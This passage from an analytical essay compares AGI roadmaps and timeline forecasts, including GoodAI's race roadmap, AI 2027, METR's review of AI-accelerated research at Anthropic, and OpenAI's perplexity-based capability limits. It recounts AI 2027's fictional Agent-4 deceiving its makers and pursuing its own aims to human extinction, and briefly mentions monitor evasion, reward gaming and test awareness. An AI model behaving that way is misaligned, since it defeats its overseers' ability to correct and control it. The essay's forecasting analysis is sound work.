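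GoodAI attaches no probabilities and describes the scenarios as a few vivid examples. The lesson it draws is that collaboration, preferably through a consortium, is one of the keys to avoiding the worst outcomes. This follows rather easily from a chart on which the consortium succeeds wherever it forms. The harder question is why C1 would give up its lead to join one, and GoodAI concedes that finding the right incentives remains one of the biggest challenges. (Present proposals to slow the race, such as *Plan A*, rely on governments to enforce cooperation.)

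GoodAI had already put this question to the public in the second round of its Challenge. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* page, the round ran from January to May 2018 and drew 59 submissions. A panel scored the shortlisted entries from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, ethics, novelty and the likelihood that the parties would accept the idea. Six entries shared $15,000 in prizes, including proposals for a guild of AI engineers and for developers to regulate themselves. The judges concluded that no submission was a complete and robust solution. Rosa (2018) announced in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that the next round would probably set more concrete targets, but GoodAI's results page lists only two rounds.

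### How much weight GoodAI gave to social factors

GoodAI's two roadmaps give very different answers to the four questions about weight.

| Sense | Skills roadmap (2016) | Race roadmap (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One part of three, on safety and the future | Nearly everything |
| Timing | No dates | No dates; competition brings forward C1's release of its AGI, by an unstated amount |
| Gating | Skills wait only for other skills | AGI needs no social condition, but both routes to a "powerful and safe" AGI pass through a consortium |
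| Endpoint | A machine that can do as many tasks as most people | A kind of society, such as one of shared abundance or great inequality |

The two roadmaps fit together badly. C1 acquires its AGI without passing any of the earlier roadmap's five stages, and those stages leave out competitors and investors. But both roadmaps include self-improvement. It is one of the built-in skills at stage 1 of the earlier roadmap, and the first scenario depends on how fast the AGI improves itself, which is the chart's clearest technical fork. Combining the roadmaps could have raised the question of which designs would improve themselves slowly enough for a consortium to form in time. That would have linked an engineering choice to a political outcome, which neither roadmap does alone.

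### What the institute left behind

The institute planned to publish its first comparison of roadmaps in early 2017 and advertised a session in Prague that April to present its first outcomes. But GoodAI's *Proposals* page, which collects the institute's publications, lists only the workshop report, the race roadmap and a guest essay by José Hernández-Orallo, a specialist in measuring intelligence. It does not list the promised visual summary. The last event GoodAI lists is the race workshop of May 2017. GoodAI still describes the institute on its website and seems never to have announced the institute's closure.

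The company also moved on from its own list of skills. The 2021/22 plan on GoodAI's *Roadmap* page covers four research areas, including lifelong learning and systems that keep learning without a fixed end. Rosa now works on video games, AI characters for those games, and autonomous drones.

The institute achieved very little as a collection of roadmaps. Its independence was doubtful because its executive director was a GoodAI researcher, although it had outside advisers. The main problem was probably that there were few roadmaps to collect. In 2016 Rosa and Feyereisl described comparable work as "sporadic" and urged other groups to publish roadmaps. Three years later Gruetzemacher and Paradice knew of only two maps or roadmaps to human-level AI, the 2009 chart and the one by Mikolov and colleagues. They did not count GoodAI's list of skills.

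## AI 2027: a dated scenario built on automated AI research

*AI 2027* explains how and when AGI is built, which GoodAI's 2018 race roadmap does not do for company C1's AGI. In the scenario, AI companies use their models to do AI research, each generation of models speeds up work on the next, and by September 2027 the leading company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who like Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, made a similar argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), ten months before the scenario appeared.

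### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures AI progress by effective compute, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He expected computing power and better algorithms each to add about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, so together they would multiply effective compute by about ten each year. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* uses the same round figure. Aschenbrenner extended this trend to 2027 and thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would by then do the work of an AI researcher. Between 2027 and 2029, automated researchers would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

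Governments become involved at about the same time. Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would launch a formal AGI project in 2027 or 2028. He also urged AI companies to guard their algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) like state secrets, to preserve America's lead.

A scorecard from mid-2026, two years after publication, rated three of his eight major predictions as on track. Models were outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, effective compute was growing at roughly the projected rate, and investment had exceeded his forecast. The predictions of an automated researcher and a government project were still unresolved, and it was too early to grade those of an intelligence explosion and superintelligence. The one clear failure was his expectation that open models, whose weights anyone can download, would fade. Chinese open models were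 only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. This hurts his political argument more than his technical one, because secrecy that preserves a lead of only a few months is a weak basis for a lasting national advantage. The failing grade does depend on a broad reading of the prediction, since the very best models were still proprietary.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which leads its rivals by three to nine months. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

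OpenBrain trains its models above all to be good at AI research, hoping to get ahead of its American competitors and China. It starts with coding because it has plenty of its own code to train on and a computer can check whether a program works. The last column of the table shows how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI than it would without it.

| Date in the scenario | System | What it can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
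|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-defined coding problems, but needs careful management | 1.5× |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best human research engineers | 3× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does all coding better, faster and more cheaply than the best humans | 4× |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with more copies running faster | Does most of the research; most human staff can no longer contribute | 10× |
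| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50× |

A system far better than any human at AI research follows in November 2027, and superintelligence in December.

These multipliers apply only to algorithms, to which Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which grows at its normal rate in the scenario. So when algorithms improve ten times as fast in June, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast.

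In AI 2027, automating all coding does surprisingly little by itself to speed up research. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times their normal speed, yet algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. Experiments still need scarce chips, and each extra hour of coding adds less than the last. Agent-3 also lacks "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. Its coding speed lets OpenBrain mass-produce exercises in which thousands of copies work on research problems together, and Agent-3 learns research taste from these. Its copies then do much of the research that leads to Agent-4.

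### How faster research shortens the later steps

For each step after the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate how long human researchers would need alone, then shorten the estimate to account for AI's help. As an invented example, suppose three steps remain and each would take humans three years. If AI speeds up research 4-fold during the first step, 12-fold during the second and 36-fold during the third, the steps take nine months, three months and one month, or 13 months in total instead of nine years. With a constant 4-fold speed-up, they would take 27 months.

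Now suppose that six months of each three-year step cannot be shortened, perhaps because a data centre is unfinished or a regulator must approve the next model. Only the other 30 months shrink, so the steps take 13.5, 8.5 and just under 7 months, or about 29 months in all. Six months is a small part of a three-year step, but these fixed months more than double the length of the accelerated sequence. The arithmetic is the same whether the delay is technical or social. Much of the disagreement about *AI 2027* is about how large this fixed part is.

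Diminishing returns also limit the feedback loop. If human researchers would run out of improvements to current methods in five to ten years, AI working 100 times as fast would run out in 18 to 37 days. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

### The quantities behind the dates

The original forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive relied heavily on time horizons, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it can complete at a given success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR originally found that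 horizons doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold growth a year). For newer models, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months (roughly tenfold a year).

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies, because nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. Their AI Futures Model, which replaced the 2025 forecasting model, uses coding uplift to predict the "Automated Coder". This milestone, slightly easier than the superhuman coder, is an AI good enough that the leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

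A simplified version of the calculation needs only three numbers. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and guessed that the Automated Coder would need 20. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus one, and he expected this gain to double every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months.

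The Automated Coder would then arrive around May 2028. Surveys of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested a doubling time nearer 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. Lifland and colleagues suspected that the staff overestimated their uplift, but reasoned that a constant bias would not affect the trend much.

The full model has two further milestones. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The group calls this last milestone AGI, although it is a much higher bar than matching people at most cognitive work.

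### A theft, a race and a vote

Until October 2027, governments in the scenario either speed up AI development or fail to slow it down. In mid-2026 China's leaders start merging the country's AI companies into a single collective around a firm called DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The American president considers nationalising OpenBrain, but the president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, argue against it, and the White House tightens security instead. OpenBrain's rivals lobby for regulation that July, but too late. Because China is losing, it approaches American diplomats about an arms-control treaty, without success. Public opinion also has little effect. About 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, and the White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance while it concentrates on winning the race.

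Money and trade policy matter more. DeepCent has the stolen model but advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips, a shortage caused partly by American export controls. The White House also has a contingency plan to take data centres from the trailing American companies, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

In October a newspaper leak causes a public outcry, and government officials and company executives form an oversight committee. It has to decide whether to continue with Agent-4, which shows signs of deceiving its makers. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, according to Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes. Agent-4 then designs its successor to serve its own aims, and AI eventually kills everyone.

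In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4's goals differ from its own and shuts it down (AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026). The government centralises computing power and brings in outside researchers, and OpenBrain returns to models whose written reasoning people can read (TBPN Digest, 2025). The resulting superintelligence obeys a committee of company leaders and officials.

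Social factors get a lot of coverage. At least five of the 14 chapters up to September 2027 are mainly about governments or jobs. The committee's vote is an unusual gate because superintelligence arrives whichever way it goes. The vote decides who or what will control the superintelligence, and perhaps how soon it comes. The endpoint, superintelligence, is purely technical. The definition of the Automated Coder mentions a company's choice, but it requires only that the company would prefer AI to its engineers, not that it actually fires them.

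Timing is harder to assess because the scenario gives no date for superintelligence in a world without a race. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have also assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes any deliberate slowdown. Investment still affects the dates because it pays for chips and researchers. In one calculation from February 2026, slower growth in training compute and staff delayed the rise from automated coding to superintelligence by roughly six months to a year.

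### The FutureSearch dissent

Forecasters from FutureSearch worked on the original timelines forecast but disagreed with its result. Five of them studied the model, made their own versions and put the median date for a superhuman coder at 2032. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists three reasons: research bottlenecks, commercial incentives at the leading companies, and government intervention. The last two are social factors. A company with customers to satisfy will presumably assign some of its chips and engineers to products instead of to automating research. In the worked example's terms, FutureSearch thought AI could speed up less of each step.

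Some of this gap may exist because the two groups answered different questions. FutureSearch explicitly allowed for government intervention. Lifland and colleagues later admitted that their supplementary material had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but that they had not thought much about it and some of them had assumed the opposite. A forecast of how fast AI could improve can differ by years from a forecast of how fast it will improve, even if both are right.

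Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, raised a related objection in January 2026, saying that people were starting to recognise the enormous inertia of the real world (HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026). This is a good argument against rapid change in the whole economy, but a weaker one against *AI 2027*, where the crucial steps take place inside one company that can rearrange its own work.

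FutureSearch moved its median from 2032 to 2031 in April 2026. By then the American government had intervened, but not to slow AI development. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to go beyond certain limits, though a federal judge had blocked the designation. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove safeguards. FutureSearch thought the bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government friction were all real, but had begun to doubt they would slow development much.

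### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project reported that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace it had predicted. Some predictions were close, such as OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. But the group had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached only 74.5%. Counting the 15 predictions individually would have raised the average to 75%, but the group averaged by category because seven of them concerned computing power.

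The prediction that matters most is AI's boost to research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this boost was at only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group explained that it had overestimated the boost at the start. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of the scenario. In an early METR experiment, experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. So in early 2026 there was very little evidence for the feedback loop on which the later dates entirely depend.

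By August 2026 the group estimated that AI progress was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Several of the scenario's clearest mistakes by then were about social factors. China's leaders did not appear to have merged the country's AI projects, although the "China Wakes Up" chapter has them start doing so in mid-2026. The biggest error was the forecast of public attention to AI, as measured by the survey the group had chosen. The American race was also much closer than expected. When the group first checked, the top companies were at most two months apart. The group's January 2026 scenario, with three closely matched companies, was partly a response to this.

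### Five sets of dates in twenty months

The AI 2027 team were never confident in the 2027 date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that each added detail makes a story less likely, and that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The team's forecasts have since moved later and then earlier again.

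| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: March 2027 in the story; Lifland's median 2030 | First forecast |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | A better model, and progress a little slower than expected |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster, and impressive coding agents |
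| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | New estimates based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, according to all the forecasters | METR's findings at Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April change, when the group shortened its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the ability an Automated Coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. None of the reasons in the table is a change in law or politics, as one would expect from forecasts of how fast AI could improve if nobody slowed it down.

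The November revision was the most dramatic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

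The group then tried several methods of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gave February 2027 after the group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Those futures had been very unlikely under the model a few months earlier, so this procedure is reliable only if the model is basically sound, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why it had been wrong. Most of the methods also depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

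### The loop inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside check so far of whether the feedback loop exists. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

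METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. That rules out the simplest social explanation, in which Anthropic just began to pour more money into training. METR's guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies on a multiplicative scale, the AI-driven part is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74,

close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.3^0.8 ≈ 1.23, and the five-month lead over *AI 2027* would probably disappear.

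There are good reasons to take the low end seriously. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmark data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison. However, METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

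Staff estimates are much higher but less useful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment, as OpenBrain's coders do. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), had already criticised the company's use of such surveys because of their small samples and framing.

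Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This makes it difficult to test roadmaps in public, since the best evidence about automated AI research may also help competitors speed it up.

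METR's findings support the first half of the loop better than the second. AI probably does speed up research at Anthropic, but the scenario also requires the resulting models to speed it up by more and more, until people contribute almost nothing. METR heard that AI still helped mainly as an assistant, with some signs of a larger autonomous role soon. This resembles OpenBrain in late 2026 more than in June 2027. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated from ratings by its models that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If the ratings are accurate, the second half of the loop may be starting too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

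Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one Gemini model's above-trend result to more computing power and investment, both of which are at least partly social factors. The contrast with Anthropic suggests that the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the speed of research, as one would expect from the modest gain from Agent-3's coding. Yet in an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Either the situation changed within weeks, or the company's index doesn't measure something its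 researchers can see.

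## The published plans of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both expect AI to do more and more AI research, the process that drives events in *AI 2027*. OpenAI has published goals and a date for this. Google DeepMind has published ways to measure AGI and a survey of what might follow it, but no targets of its own.

### OpenAI's levels, dates and goals

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Like Nilsson's employment test, this definition sets a standard only for ability, but which work counts depends on what people will pay for. If AI makes translation almost free, translation may no longer count as economically valuable work, even though the machines are as good at it as before.

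In July 2024 Bloomberg reported on a five-level scale that OpenAI had shown its staff:

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents can act on a user's behalf for days at a time.
4. Innovators can help to invent things.
5. Organisations can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI placed itself at level 1 at the time, close to level 2. The scale works as a roadmap only if the levels have to come in this order, and there is little reason to think they do. Plenty of people run a shop competently without being able to solve doctorate-level problems, and people run organisations without inventing anything, so it isn't clear why agents should come after reasoners, or organisations after innovators. The scale also leaves out money, law and dates.

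OpenAI added dates in October 2025, aiming for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The company's plan of June 2026, *Built for broad benefit*, is more cautious. In it, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, write that they believe AI systems may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, in tandem with its staff. A system that did a third of the research alongside people would fit this wording but miss the October target. Altman and Pachocki don't explain the difference. They may have become less confident in the technology, or they may want to keep people involved, since they also write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

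In its June plan, OpenAI aims to build the automated researcher, speed up economic growth while sharing the gains widely, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Altman and Pachocki justify the automated researcher partly on safety grounds. They regard alignment as a hard research problem and think people will need AI to test ideas and find mistakes. But the same system would also speed up work on more capable models, so automation would make AI safer only if alignment research keeps up.

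The economic goal and the personal AGI are about diffusion, the spread of a technology into use. Neither has a date or a measure of success. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. They also want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, but none of OpenAI's steps in the plan depends on that organisation existing.

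OpenAI reports that its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, used them only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was consuming more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000 a day. These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster the research goes, and the previous section's evidence from Anthropic suggests that the two can differ widely.

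### AGI as a term in a contract

For almost seven years, the word "AGI" also had legal force in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, because a clause said that Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI needed money for computing power and agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

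The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle a dispute about whether the company had reached AGI. A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, which were $100 billion. This left open how anyone would judge a system's ability to earn money it had not yet earned. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

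If the panel had verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure service would no longer have been the exclusive cloud provider for the API that software developers use to access OpenAI's models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted through 2030 unless the panel verified AGI sooner, so a verdict in January 2027 would have ended them almost four years early. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which is presumably why neither company had the final say.

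This arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* announced new terms. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI keeps sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The same verdict in January 2027 would now apparently change nothing between the companies, because their obligations end on fixed dates. With billions of dollars at stake, the two firms seem to have found it easier to agree on dates than on AGI. By then some technology executives were saying that AGI had already arrived.

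### A speed limit measured in perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits to their models' capability, measured mainly by perplexity, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written chain of thought.

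Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the score depends on the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The log-perplexity is the average of their negative natural logarithms:

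(0.22 + 0.69 + 1.61) / 3 ≈ 0.84.

The perplexity is e^0.84 ≈ 2.3, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the hardest token a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2 and matched the first model on the rest, log-perplexity would fall to 0.71 and perplexity to 2.0.

OpenAI's scores on its own internal code have fallen by about this much. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

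| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki favors the measure because other AI tests keep becoming obsolete. GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks from GPT-3's time, whereas researchers have tracked perplexity throughout. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he expects more surprises in the 0.68–0.70 range. He also thinks AI could produce an avalanche of improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. This weakens the June plan's safety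 argument for an automated researcher, unless something else slows capability work.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, extended the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. To pass a limit, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor its models. They report that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. They say this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other companies were being as careful.

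Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Outsiders also can't verify scores on OpenAI's private code. The proposal relies on agreement among developers and gives governments no specific role, although the June plan had favoured an international organisation.

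Pachocki concedes that the measure has several weaknesses. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare, an objection that Microsoft's AI chief also raised, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Some text is also inherently unpredictable, so nobody knows the lowest achievable score or how close a limit of 0.68 would be to it. If the lowest achievable score were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would be half of the possible improvement, but if it were 0.30, the same fall would be only 17%.

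### Kaplan's objections

The most detailed reply came from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool. He objected to using it as a limit mainly because it leaves out everything after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards on tasks.

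OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Kaplan's figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
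| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is considerably more capable. The first three models differ mostly in what happened after pretraining. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses are nearly identical, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, as people tend to do once a measurement becomes a target. If only pretraining were limited, they might use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can lead a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's tests, bigger pretrained models have behaved somewhat better. On an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because four models from one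 company differ in many ways, and Kaplan admits that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the result.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi noted that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the company introduced its reasoning models during that period. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of that progress. But pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more informative now than it was in 2024.

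The obvious alternative, a limit on computing power, has trouble of its own. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and perplexity at least registers that improvement when it happens in pretraining. Kaplan would combine several checks:

- benchmarks of finished models, along with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring
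- measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the companies
- a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model internally to develop its successor

The two scientists disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki also wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit based on perplexity alone, but much weaker evidence against using it as one measure among several.

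### How Google DeepMind measures AGI

Google DeepMind's best-known contribution to the definition of AGI is a November 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues to rank systems by both performance and generality. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled adult. "Competent" systems match at least the median skilled adult, and "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. A chess program can be superhuman at one narrow task and have no general ability. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its contemporaries as emerging AGI, and found no system that qualified as competent AGI.

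Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates systems by what they can do, whether or not anyone has deployed them. Its reason is that deployment brings in legal and social obstacles that have nothing to do with ability. Few roadmaps explain so explicitly why they leave social factors out of the endpoint. The reason is sensible for a measurement, but it means the scale can't be used to determine when AGI will affect anyone.

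In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a framework that replaces the single ladder with a profile of separate mental abilities. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Problem-solving and social cognition are composite faculties that draw on several of the others. As at the 2009 workshop, "social" refers here to the machine's ability to interpret people and respond appropriately.

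Researchers test an AI system on tasks for each faculty that were not in its training data, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and then see where the system falls within the range of human scores. A system might beat 95% of adults at reasoning and 90% at memory but only 20% at learning. Its average would place it well above the typical adult, but the separate scores would show that it might fail at a job where the work changes every week. The framework describes the goal more than how to reach it, because it does not specify the order in which the faculties should improve. Google DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests of five faculties, including learning and metacognition, that existing benchmarks covered poorly.

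### Four pathways beyond AGI

*From AGI to ASI*, the June 2026 Google DeepMind report that supplied the growth rates for effective compute, starts at the point where these measures stop. Genewein and colleagues treat AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is Morris's "competent" level. They say an artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because experts with better technology could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

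Behind both thresholds is a theoretical measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's co-authors. It adds up an agent's performance on every task a computer could pose:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V.

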